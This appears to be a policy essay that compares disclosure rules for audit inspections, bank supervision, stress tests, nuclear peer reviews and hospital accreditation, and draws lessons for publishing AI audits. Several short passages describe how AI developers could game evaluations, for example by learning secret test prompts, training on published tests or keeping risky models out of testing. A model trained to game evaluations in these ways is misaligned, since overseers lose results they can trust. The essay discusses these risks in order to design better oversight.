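A count of findings can be misleading. In the same data, the share of inspected Big Four audits with faults in this area rose from under 4 percent in 2010 to almost 33 percent in 2013. Inspectors had started to look harder, and the firms surely did not become eight times worse in three years.

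### Separating inspection from publication

DeFond and Lennox can't show whether firms responded to the inspectors or to the publicity, because a firm receives its report at about the same time as the public. However, the motives they describe don't depend much on the public reading the reports. Poor inspection results harm auditors' pay and chances of promotion, and the PCAOB can penalize both firms and individuals. They also cite interviews in which auditors said clients took little interest in the details of the reports.

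Studies of foreign firms get closer to the effect of inspection itself. The PCAOB must inspect any firm that audits a company registered with the SEC, but some governments have barred it from their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, and found better audits where it had access. The result held in countries with and without their own audit regulator. But the comparison is between inspection followed by a public report and no inspection, so it measures the combined effect of inspection and publication.

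Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied non-US-listed clients of foreign auditors in 55 countries. An auditor's first inspection improved these audits too, beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection. The PCAOB oversees audits of companies in US markets, so its inspectors had no reason to examine this work. Their criticism apparently changed how the firms operated. Criticism of an AI developer's testing procedures might similarly improve models that no outsider has examined.

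Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices respond more strongly to companies' earnings news once their auditors come under PCAOB oversight, which suggests that investors trust the figures more. This result reflects the whole oversight regime, not the inspection reports specifically. Shroff tried to separate improvements in accounts from increases in their credibility, using the PCAOB's inspections of foreign auditors from 2005 onwards as a natural experiment in which accounts improved first and became more credible later. Publication could matter at the later stage, since investors can't reward an improvement they don't know about.

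On balance, the accounting evidence supports compulsory inspection more strongly than it supports publication. Nobody has been able to observe the same inspections without public reports, so publication may have had a larger effect than these studies can detect.

### Firms that left, switched reviewers or cheated

Accounting firms can avoid the PCAOB only by giving up public-company audits, and many small ones did. Lennox and Pittman counted 103 firms that announced their withdrawal between the passage of the Act and the end of 2007. They also cite research on 47 small firms that stopped these audits in 2002 and 2003, mainly to avoid the PCAOB's scrutiny. Udeh found that the number of faults in a published Part II report affected small firms' decisions to deregister. Such exits aren't necessarily harmful, since DeFond and Lennox found that the Act improved audits partly by driving out small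 firms that did poor work.

Peer review was easier to leave. Many firms did so once PCAOB inspections began, and those with the worst earlier reviews were the most likely to. The reviews that continued were narrower, covering mostly private-company audits, and public companies paid less attention to them.

Firms had also been able to choose their own peer reviewers. Of 26 firms that received a modified or adverse review, 18 (69 percent) hired a different reviewer for the next one, compared with 32 percent of the 881 firms with better reviews. Lennox and Pittman found weaker evidence that switching brought firms better verdicts than they would otherwise have received. The switching pattern is direct evidence of the shopping for lenient auditors that Brundage and colleagues fear in AI, and it occurred in a system that published its verdicts.

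A firm can't replace a PCAOB inspector, but KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, found a way to improve its results by learning in advance which of its audits the board planned to inspect. It hired a PCAOB employee, and from 2015 to 2017 senior staff obtained this confidential information, some of it from a person who still worked at the board. They used it to review and revise the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In June 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

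Burnat and Davidson simulate the same tactic with a company that knows which rounds an auditor will check. KPMG didn't need to improve all its audits if it could identify the ones that would be inspected. Better inspection results would then have misled everyone who relied on them, including the PCAOB. The case shows that a firm facing important inspections may try to undermine the sampling, but it doesn't show that publication caused the cheating, because KPMG's staff also had reasons to fear the regulator and to protect their careers. The scandal also harmed several inspected clients, because a public trial revealed their names.

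Conditional publication moved slowly in KPMG's case. The board released the quality-control criticisms from the firm's 2014 and 2015 inspection reports in January 2019.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. Inspections have continued, and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* keeps the one-year and three-year cycles. Firms have not permanently solved the problem the board singled out in 2010. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still listed audits of internal controls among the areas with recurring faults from 2022 to 2024.

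The newest doubts are about the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues there is reason to suspect pressure on the PCAOB to overlook problems at the largest firms. This is only a suspicion, but more lenient inspections would also make the published results look better.

### Applying the rule to AI

Several features of the PCAOB would suit frontier AI. A developer could not shut out an inspector with compulsory access by cancelling a contract, or replace one it disliked. Secret sampling would also be useful, though the KPMG case suggests that the selections need protection. A developer that hired an evaluator's staff could learn which prompts or systems the next test would cover, and train its model to pass.

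This timetable would be too slow for AI, because a developer could release several models before criticism of its quality controls became public. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, the report came out an average of 8.5 months after the inspection ended. Firms then had a year to fix any criticism of their quality controls, so it could not become public until about 20 months after inspectors had finished. Some cases take longer. The PCAOB began one inspection of Deloitte in October 2009 and issued the report in December 2011, which gave the firm until December 2012 to fix any criticisms in Part II.

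A 12-month period would also raise the question of what counts as a fix. Suppose inspectors find that a model helps users make a pathogen, and the developer withdraws the model in month ten. The developer could argue that it has fixed the problem, and the finding would stay private. But the model's successor may have the same flaw, especially if it was trained on similar data. A rule for AI would need to end the remediation period when the developer releases a successor, or require inspectors to test the successor before they accept the fix.

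Twelve months makes more sense for faults in how a developer is run. If managers can overrule the safety staff without leaving a record, replacing the model doesn't solve the problem, and it may take months to show that a new procedure works. The PCAOB's Part II covers this kind of fault, which was also the kind that mattered most to clients in the peer reviews.

For AI, however, there is a case for reversing the PCAOB's order by publishing organizational criticisms promptly and withholding technical details until the flaws are fixed. The board can publish faults in individual audits immediately because the clients are anonymous and readers could do little harm with the information. An AI developer has only a few frontier models, so omitting a model's name would hide very little, and attackers could exploit an unfixed jailbreak. Disclosing a weakness in the developer's management is usually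 safer.

Anyone proposing a similar body for AI also has to decide how much outsiders may learn about criticisms that a developer has fixed. If those criticisms stay completely secret, outsiders can't check whether the regulator accepts weak fixes. The regulator could publish the number of criticisms it has closed, their general subject and how long each fix took. Outsiders could then judge the regulator's work, and the developer would avoid most of the harm from disclosure.

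## Banks: what supervisors did once their orders became public

Most research on the PCAOB is about how accounting firms and their clients behaved, but US banking provides evidence about how inspectors behave. Until August 1989, bank regulators generally issued formal orders in secret. A new law then required them to publish every final order, which let researchers compare the same agencies' behavior before and after the change.

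### What regulators publish and what they keep secret

Examiners rate each US bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS after the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The ratings are good at predicting which banks will fail within a year, so they would be useful to depositors, but they are confidential. Regulators argue that bankers would be less frank with examiners if the results were public, according to the working paper *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015).

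When examiners find problems at a bank, supervisors can start with informal measures, such as a memorandum of understanding. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018) note in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* that informal actions are typically confidential and far more numerous than formal orders. They also found signs that informal actions influenced how banks managed their capital before the 2007–09 financial crisis, so supervisors can put pressure on a bank without publicity.

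Supervisors issue formal orders as a last resort. An order may require a bank to stop an unsafe practice or raise more capital, and a bank that violates it risks a fine or the loss of its deposit insurance. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed publishing these orders so that depositors could monitor banks more closely. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea, and the proposal stalled. After a wave of savings-and-loan failures, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which required supervisors to publish their formal orders.

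### How supervisors changed

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared enforcement before and after FIRREA. Their main difficulty was that the earlier orders were secret. But the law also required regulators to publish the termination of an order, so when they ended an old order after August 1989, the termination document showed which bank had received it and when.

The sample in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, an early draft by Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), covers 1985 to 1997. It includes 1,105 commercial banks that received a severe order and 920 banks of similar size in the same counties that did not. A later draft added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that the researchers collected by hand from the National Archives, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Some estimates changed between drafts, so the figures below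 are less certain than the direction of the results.

Supervisors issued more orders and issued them sooner. In the 2019 draft, banks were five times as likely to receive an order after the law as banks in similar financial condition were before it. Supervisors also stepped in when a bank's capital had fallen less and its share of bad loans was lower.

Supervisors also relied more on figures that anyone could look up. The table, from the same draft, compares a bank at the 75th percentile of each measure with one at the 25th. A value of 1 means the two banks were equally likely to receive an order.

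| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing assets (mostly bad loans) | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital ratio | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Return on assets | about 1 | 0.76 |

Before the law, a bank's capital ratio was almost unrelated to whether it received an order. Afterwards, a well-capitalized bank was about half as likely to receive one as a poorly capitalized bank. The change for bad loans was smaller in the 2020 draft, where the ratio rose from 1.48 to 1.75.

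Kleymenova and Tomy connect this to a theory that supervisors will use less of their private information once outsiders can see what they do. A supervisor can more easily defend a decision publicly if it rests on a published capital ratio than if it rests on an examiner's doubts about the chief executive. But the study doesn't observe private information directly. Published figures predicted orders better after the orders became public, which could happen even if examiners were gathering as much confidential information as before.

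The orders became harder to read. Chicago Booth reports that their average length rose by 46 percent and that readers needed another 5.5 years of education to understand them. They contained more numbers but also more boilerplate, so the longer orders were not necessarily more informative. Kleymenova and Tomy see these changes as a sign that regulators were protecting their reputations. A more mundane possible explanation is that agencies relied more on templates because they were issuing many more orders.

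### What happened to the banks

Total deposits at banks under a published order fell 3.2 to 7 percent relative to banks under a secret one, depending on how Kleymenova and Tomy matched them. Compared with similar banks that received no order, banks under published orders lost about 25 percent of their uninsured deposits and 15 percent of their insured ones. Much of the loss relative to banks with no order probably reflects troubled banks shrinking for other reasons, since insured depositors had little to fear from a failure. Local newspapers covered only about a tenth of the orders, but the banks they covered lost more deposits.

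Banks under published orders also reduced their bad loans by more, and in the matched comparison their capital ratios rose by about 0.4 percentage points more. Part of that gain may have come from the banks shrinking. Banks that received orders had an average capital ratio of 6.8 percent. If a bank with that ratio loses deposits worth 2.6 percent of its assets, as the matched banks did, and shrinks by the same amount, its ratio rises to about 7.0 percent without any new capital, which would account for almost half the gain.

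Despite these improvements, banks that received an order after the law were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks that received one before it, and they failed nearly nine months earlier, according to the 2020 draft. Closing an insolvent bank early limits losses to the insurance fund, but a run can also destroy a bank that would have recovered. The failure figures alone don't show how many banks of each kind failed, so we can't tell from them whether the increase was harmful.

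### What the study can't separate

Besides requiring publication, FIRREA increased the penalties regulators could impose and gave them more resources, and it came in the middle of a banking crisis. Any of these could have produced more orders. To try to rule them out, Kleymenova and Tomy controlled for a bank's distance from the regulator's nearest office and for the leniency of state supervisors. They also compared the years before the law with 1994 to 1998, after the worst of the crisis, and found similar results.

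The best evidence in *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) comes from differences in local newspaper circulation. After the law, supervisors became 40 percent more likely to issue orders in counties with higher news circulation, and they intervened there 31 percent faster. New powers and budgets applied across the country, so they don't readily explain why supervisors became stricter where more people would read about the orders. The crisis may still have affected these counties differently, but Kleymenova and Tomy report that their results hold after they account for the crisis and for competition from savings-and-loan institutions.

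The greater weight on capital could also have come from a change in the mix of orders. One type of order in the sample is meant specifically to make banks protect their capital. If regulators began to use it more, capital ratios would predict orders better even if publication had no effect.

The data also undercount early secret orders and so probably exaggerate the fivefold increase. The researchers found these orders through public termination documents, so they missed orders such as one issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988, which left none. They reduced this bias by going back only four years before the law, since orders usually lasted two to four years.

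The problem is worse for failures. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1987 would probably be missing too. Banks known to have had secret orders had therefore mostly survived until at least 1989, which makes banks with published orders look more fragile by comparison. The National Archives orders help but cover only part of the earlier period, so the evidence that publication made supervisors stricter is stronger than the evidence that it made banks fail.

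### Publishing the results of stress tests

A stress test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve publishes the results and uses them to set the stress capital buffer, which is extra capital that each bank must hold. The results of the first US test, in 2009, had to be public because officials ran it to restore confidence in the banks, as Barr (2025) recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*.

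*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) reviews the theory on whether to publish each bank's results. The case for publication is that investors can charge a risky bank more for funds and that the public can see whether the supervisor is doing its job.

Publishing test results can stop banks from insuring one another. Banks can agree to cover one another's losses as long as nobody knows who will suffer them, but once a test identifies the weak banks, the strong ones have no reason to take part. A bank that cares about its published score may also choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are better for its business. Publication can also set off a run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Kleymenova and Tomy cite Anbil (2018), who found that depositors withdrew money from banks during the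 Great Depression after learning that the banks had borrowed from the central bank.

Traders may also stop doing their own research if the supervisor publishes its findings, and the supervisor would then learn less from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still conclude that publishing stress-test results is beneficial because it makes the financial system more stable, even if some banks behave less efficiently.

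The argument about candour applies more to ordinary examinations than to stress tests, because a stress test relies heavily on data and a model, while an examiner also depends on what bankers volunteer. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publishing routine examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. In the model in *Disclosure of stress test results*, banks tell the truth only if the regulator is lenient about some of the problems they admit. A regulator that publishes its results spends more on monitoring and sets capital requirements too high, because it can't match them closely to each bank's risk. But leniency has drawbacks too, and in the model publication is the better choice when the regulator's own estimates are relatively inaccurate.

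### Publishing the test itself

Goldstein and Sapra advised the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret so that banks would not "study to the test", according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*. They wanted it to publish detailed information about each bank's risks instead, so that investors could judge whether a bank had cheated.

The Federal Reserve has since moved toward more disclosure about its stress tests. In December 2024, banking trade associations sued for the right to comment on the tests' models and scenarios. Critics had argued that the models and scenarios worked as binding rules and that the law therefore required public consultation, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explains. The same month, the Federal Reserve announced plans to disclose its models, and it published detailed proposals in October 2025. The model documents would generally include equations,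 variables and coefficients, according to a Federal Reserve memo (2025).

One governor, Barr, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that disclosure would weaken the test and invite gaming. If the published model underestimated losses on a certain kind of commercial loan, any bank could improve its score by making more of those loans. If many banks did, they would all be exposed to the same error. Outsiders might spot the error and report it, but banks have more reason to report errors that raise their capital requirements than errors that lower them.

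Consultation also took time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying this was the stagnation he had expected. The models in the 2026 test were largely unchanged.

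*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1. The Federal Reserve must now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. A bank whose results imply a buffer of 3 percent one year and 5 percent the next would need 4 percent. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their total. Barr dissented again, arguing that the test would lose its credibility. No bank has gone through a test under the new rules, so nobody can yet tell who is right.

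### What an AI auditor might do with a public audience

If AI regulators respond as bank supervisors did, having to publish their orders would lead them to act earlier and more often. This forecast fits government agencies better than auditors hired by developers. A supervisor who worries about looking weak can become stricter because banks can't dismiss their supervisors, whereas a hired auditor also has to worry about losing the client.

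Bank supervisors and AI auditors might both favour evidence that outsiders can check. Suppose an auditor learns from two engineers that managers pressed them to cut a safety test short, and also finds that the developer posted a required document nine days late. The delay is easy to prove and safe to publish. The pressure on the engineers matters more, but the developer will dispute it and the engineers may not want to be identified. A publication rule could make it harder for auditors to fall back on easy findings by requiring them to state in each report how many employees they interviewed and which internal records they examined.

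Boilerplate is easier to detect than missing evidence. Once several reports are public, anyone can measure how much text an auditor copies from one developer's report to the next, much as Kleymenova and Tomy did with bank orders. Regulators could also require specific answers, such as the date of each test and the model version tested, instead of general assurances.

To preserve candour, an AI rule could follow banking and keep interviews and working papers confidential while publishing formal conclusions. But an auditor who wants to avoid a public dispute might then handle serious problems through private warnings. Kleymenova and Tomy can't show how often bank supervisors did this, because their data don't include informal actions. An AI regulator could at least publish the number of private warnings each year.

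Fear of runs is a weaker reason for secrecy in AI than in banking. A depositor has to withdraw before the bank runs out of money, but a company that uses an AI model gains little by cancelling before other customers do. The stronger reason is that developers could train on a published test and attackers could learn from it. That supports publishing results while keeping the exact prompts secret. But the prompts may be hard to keep secret if failing a test brings a legal penalty, because developers could argue, as the banks did, that the test is a binding rule they have a right to see. Evaluators could compromise by publishing each set of prompts after they stop using it, so that outsiders could check the quality of old tests without seeing the next one.

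## Nuclear plants and hospitals: inspection reports kept confidential

Bank regulators keep examination ratings secret partly so that bankers will speak frankly. The US nuclear industry keeps the reports from its own inspections confidential for the same reason. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates every commercial nuclear plant in the country. US plants have since become considerably safer. If confidentiality is one of the reasons, requiring AI audits to be published could make them less useful.

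### The case for confidentiality

Inspectors need to learn much about a plant that its records don't show, such as whether operators skip a step in a procedure or managers discourage complaints about a faulty valve. Operators who know these things may keep quiet if they expect their remarks to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) makes this argument in its own section of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants. According to INPO, frank talk with plant staff depends on an assurance that it will use the information privately and constructively.

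Confidentiality may also make inspectors more candid. INPO's teams give chief executives subjective, "often intuitive" comments so that a company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant. If those comments were public, inspectors might leave out their hunches, much as bank supervisors seem to have relied more on published figures once they had to publish their orders.

A private inspector can also set standards well above the legal minimum. INPO measures plants against "standards of excellence", so a plant can obey every federal rule and still receive a long list of criticisms. If those lists were public, neighbours might take them as proof of danger and lawyers might cite them in court. Plant owners, who help write the standards, would then have a reason to lower them.

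### How INPO puts pressure on plants

About every two years, a plant hosts either a full peer review or a smaller visit. Full reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 specialists, some from other companies' plants. They watch people work, test operating crews in a simulator and examine areas ranging from maintenance to leadership. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive.

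The other chief executives learn the rating too. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It reported that at an annual conference, INPO's president met privately with the heads of the 26 companies that then ran nuclear plants and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, in front of all the guests.

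A poor rating also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual company that insures plant owners' property, charges plants with top ratings less. According to the National Commission, no company had tried to leave INPO, and any that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight and would probably face a quick discussion about losing its coverage.

INPO has no legal power over plants, and the most it can do is suspend a company's membership. It still had influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where from December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. These concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the owner's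 recovery plan, and in 1988 the company's leaders lost their jobs.

Peach Bottom shows that confidential criticism can have serious consequences when it reaches people with power over a company. It also shows the limits of peer pressure, since more than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and INPO, unlike the NRC, could not close the plant.

### Whether confidentiality made plants safer

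Joseph Rees gives the best-known account of this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and considers it a surprising success. His title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the companies. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each company had kept to itself. Afterwards they united, partly because they saw badly run plants as a threat to their own survival.

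The National Commission also concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. Compared with the 1980s, the industry had cut its collective radiation accident rates by a factor of six, and automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO recently reported record-high performance at the end of 2024, although emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

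These improvements don't show that confidentiality works. Every company licensed to run a US commercial plant has belonged to INPO continuously, so nobody can compare members to non-members, or plants with public INPO reports to plants with private ones. INPO also introduced inspections, training standards and the sharing of lessons from accidents, while the NRC continued its own public oversight. Even if INPO deserves much of the credit, no study has separated the effect of confidentiality from the effects of these other measures.

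The ratings are hard to interpret. When the National Commission wrote its report, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Plants may have improved that much, or INPO may have become more lenient, but outsiders can't check which. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

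INPO has also widened access to its reports while maintaining its claim about candour. When the National Commission reported, NEIL could look at the ratings in INPO's office but got no copies. INPO now gives it copies of the evaluation reports. Plant staff evidently keep talking to inspectors even though an insurer will read the results. But NEIL belongs to the industry, so this is weak evidence of how staff would react if journalists could read the reports too.

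### What the public did not learn

INPO supplements public regulation. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, and if INPO discovers a violation of federal rules that the plant hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at plants had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or base regulatory action on them.

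Private inspection had nevertheless displaced some public oversight. In 1982 the NRC reduced its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also normally issued a public notice when a problem at one plant might affect others, but in about 12 cases over two years it didn't, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen of those it would otherwise have issued.

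In February 1990, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were drafting a notice about relief valves with incorrect settings at three plants when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent the industry a report on the same problem. The NRC abandoned its draft. Engineers still got the warning, but the public would not learn that the NRC thought the problem might be widespread. People could find only the reports of individual incidents that plants had to file with the NRC. The General Accounting Office recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject.

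In 1993, Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, obtained leaked copies of confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the problems INPO identified. INPO listed 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC addressed 13 of them. The newspaper could not confirm that the leaked reports were authentic.

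The NRC told Senator Joseph Lieberman that the comparison raised concerns that needed evaluation, and it began checking the findings for Millstone, a plant in his state of Connecticut. But it also argued, including in its review of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, that it and INPO had different missions. INPO pushes plants to meet rising standards, so it would list more faults even if plant staff were equally frank with both organizations.

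Defenders of confidentiality can use this comparison to argue that INPO found more because people trusted it, while critics can reply that the public never saw most of what it found. To tell whether INPO found more because people were more candid with it or because its standards differed from the NRC's, a researcher would have to know which problems the NRC's inspectors missed and which they left out as outside their remit.

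### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

Critical Mass had already tried to get INPO documents legally. In 1984 it filed a request with the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records. It asked for the reports on significant plant incidents that INPO gave the NRC voluntarily, not for INPO's evaluations of individual plants. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

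Under the 1974 *National Parks* decision, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting the first condition because it had the power to demand the reports. Its better argument was that the reports would be less candid if it compelled them.

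A trial judge accepted that argument in 1986, but an appeals panel sent the case back for more evidence. In 1990 the judge sided with the NRC again, reasoning that releasing the reports would create "antagonism" and so make the agency less effective, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991). A second appeals panel also asked for more evidence, this time testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

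That testimony would have been the most direct evidence on the candour argument. But the full appeals court set aside the panel's decision and reheard the case, so the request lapsed. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1992), seven of the eleven judges adopted a simpler test, under which information that a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO didn't release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them.

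The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a promise of confidentiality would discourage future cooperation. This may be true, but the court assumed it without testing it. The claim is also about whether INPO would keep handing over its reports, not whether a plant worker would speak less frankly.

Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could now keep safety information secret by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote for the four dissenters that companies could make a category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough, and that no judge would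 check whether this custom was reasonable.

The Supreme Court extended this protection in 2019, in a case about grocery shops. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the Department to release the figures because the shops had shown that some commercial harm was likely but not that it would be substantial, according to FDLI's 2020 article *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association did.

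The association won 6–3, with Ginsburg, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissenting in part. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports the holding that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information would still qualify without that assurance. Companies no longer have to prove substantial competitive harm, even for information they must provide.

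These cases show that giving an AI audit report to a federal agency doesn't guarantee public access to it. If the agency promises confidentiality and the developer has kept the report private, Exemption 4 will probably protect any commercial information in it. Legislators who want audit findings published therefore need to require publication explicitly rather than rely on freedom-of-information requests.

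### The hospital proposal of 2017

US hospitals have a similar mixture of public and private inspection. A hospital must meet federal standards to receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It can show that it meets them by passing an inspection by a state agency or a government-approved private accreditor. The public can obtain the state agencies' reports but generally not the accreditors'.

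In 2017 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed that accreditors publish their inspection reports and hospitals' plans for correcting any faults found. Supporters argued that patients should be able to see safety problems no matter who had inspected the hospital. CMS was also concerned that state inspectors rechecking accredited hospitals were finding serious faults that accreditors had not reported. Publication would let outsiders judge the accreditors as well as the hospitals.

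Accreditors and hospitals made much the same argument as INPO. They said accreditation is meant to help hospitals improve and that staff would be less open about problems if findings became public. They also warned that patients could misread technical reports and that a hospital inspected against demanding standards could look worse than one inspected against basic ones.

CMS withdrew the proposal the same year because ordering accreditors to publish their inspection reports could have looked like a way around the Social Security Act. The Act generally forbids CMS to disclose those reports, with exceptions such as reports connected to enforcement action. Because the reason was legal, the withdrawal didn't settle whether publication would have made hospital staff less candid.

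The rechecks by state inspectors raise doubts about the candour argument. INPO's confidential reports listed more problems than the NRC's public ones, but hospital accreditors working in confidence missed serious problems that state inspectors found, so confidentiality evidently doesn't guarantee a tough inspection. Accreditors compete for hospitals' fees, which may matter more than whether their reports are published. INPO's members pay it too, but they have no rival institute to turn to.

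### How surgical report cards changed who was treated

Publication can also affect the people a safety rule is meant to protect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the data don't capture. A surgeon could therefore improve their score by operating on fewer high-risk patients.

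In a hypothetical example, a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 2 percent risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10 percent risk. The expected death rate is 3.6 percent. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients and treats ten more low-risk ones instead, the rate falls to 2.8 percent, although the surgery is no better. Adjusting fully for the difference in risk would remove this advantage, but an imperfect adjustment would leave part of it.

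*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether report cards had this kind of effect. It compared changes among Medicare patients in the two states with changes in states that had no report cards. It covered everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery. Including all heart attack patients was essential because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. If surgeons were avoiding the sickest patients, the harm would show up in this larger group even while results for surgery improved.

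After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier before surgery than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were selecting healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

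The study is strong evidence that publication can change whom providers treat, but not that inspectors' reports should be secret. Report cards score the results of treatment, whereas INPO and hospital accreditors describe faults in how an organization works. A closer AI equivalent of report cards would be a published failure rate for each model. A developer could lower that rate by keeping its riskier models or uses out of the test. To detect this, outside monitors would need a list of all the developer's models and uses, tested or not, just as the researchers needed data on all heart attack patients.

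### Whether the nuclear model would suit AI

The candour argument has some force for AI, particularly for audits that depend on interviews and for outside evaluators who work at developers' sites. But confidentiality in the nuclear industry comes with safeguards that AI lacks. The NRC can close a plant and publishes its own findings, and an insurer can raise premiums after a bad private rating. No federal agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses plants. If a confidential AI audit reached only the developer's managers, they could ignore it.

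The National Commission used coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, as an example of what can happen when an industry polices itself without a strong regulator. US electric utilities had opposed rules on coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the waste. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

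AI developers would also find peer inspection harder than nuclear companies do. The National Commission noted that nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, while oil companies have more varied technology and might not want competitors to see it. AI developers are closer to the oil companies in this respect. Engineers who inspected another developer's training methods could bring valuable secrets back to their employer, and meetings at which rivals discussed delaying a risky model could raise antitrust questions. A professional auditor that has no model would avoid the first problem but lack the current experience that INPO gets by borrowing staff from other plants.

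If legislators allow confidential AI audits, GAO's recommendation to the NRC suggests one limit on that confidentiality. A regulator that learns of a flaw likely to affect several developers could issue its own public warning, even if an industry body has already alerted those developers. The warning could omit which developer found the flaw and who reported it. It would then put little pressure on that developer, but it would tell the other developers' customers what to ask about.

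## Software flaws: deadlines for publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software usually warn the company privately first, much as INPO warned nuclear plants. But many also set a date on which they will publish the details, even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. The date usually comes from the researcher's own policy, not from a law.

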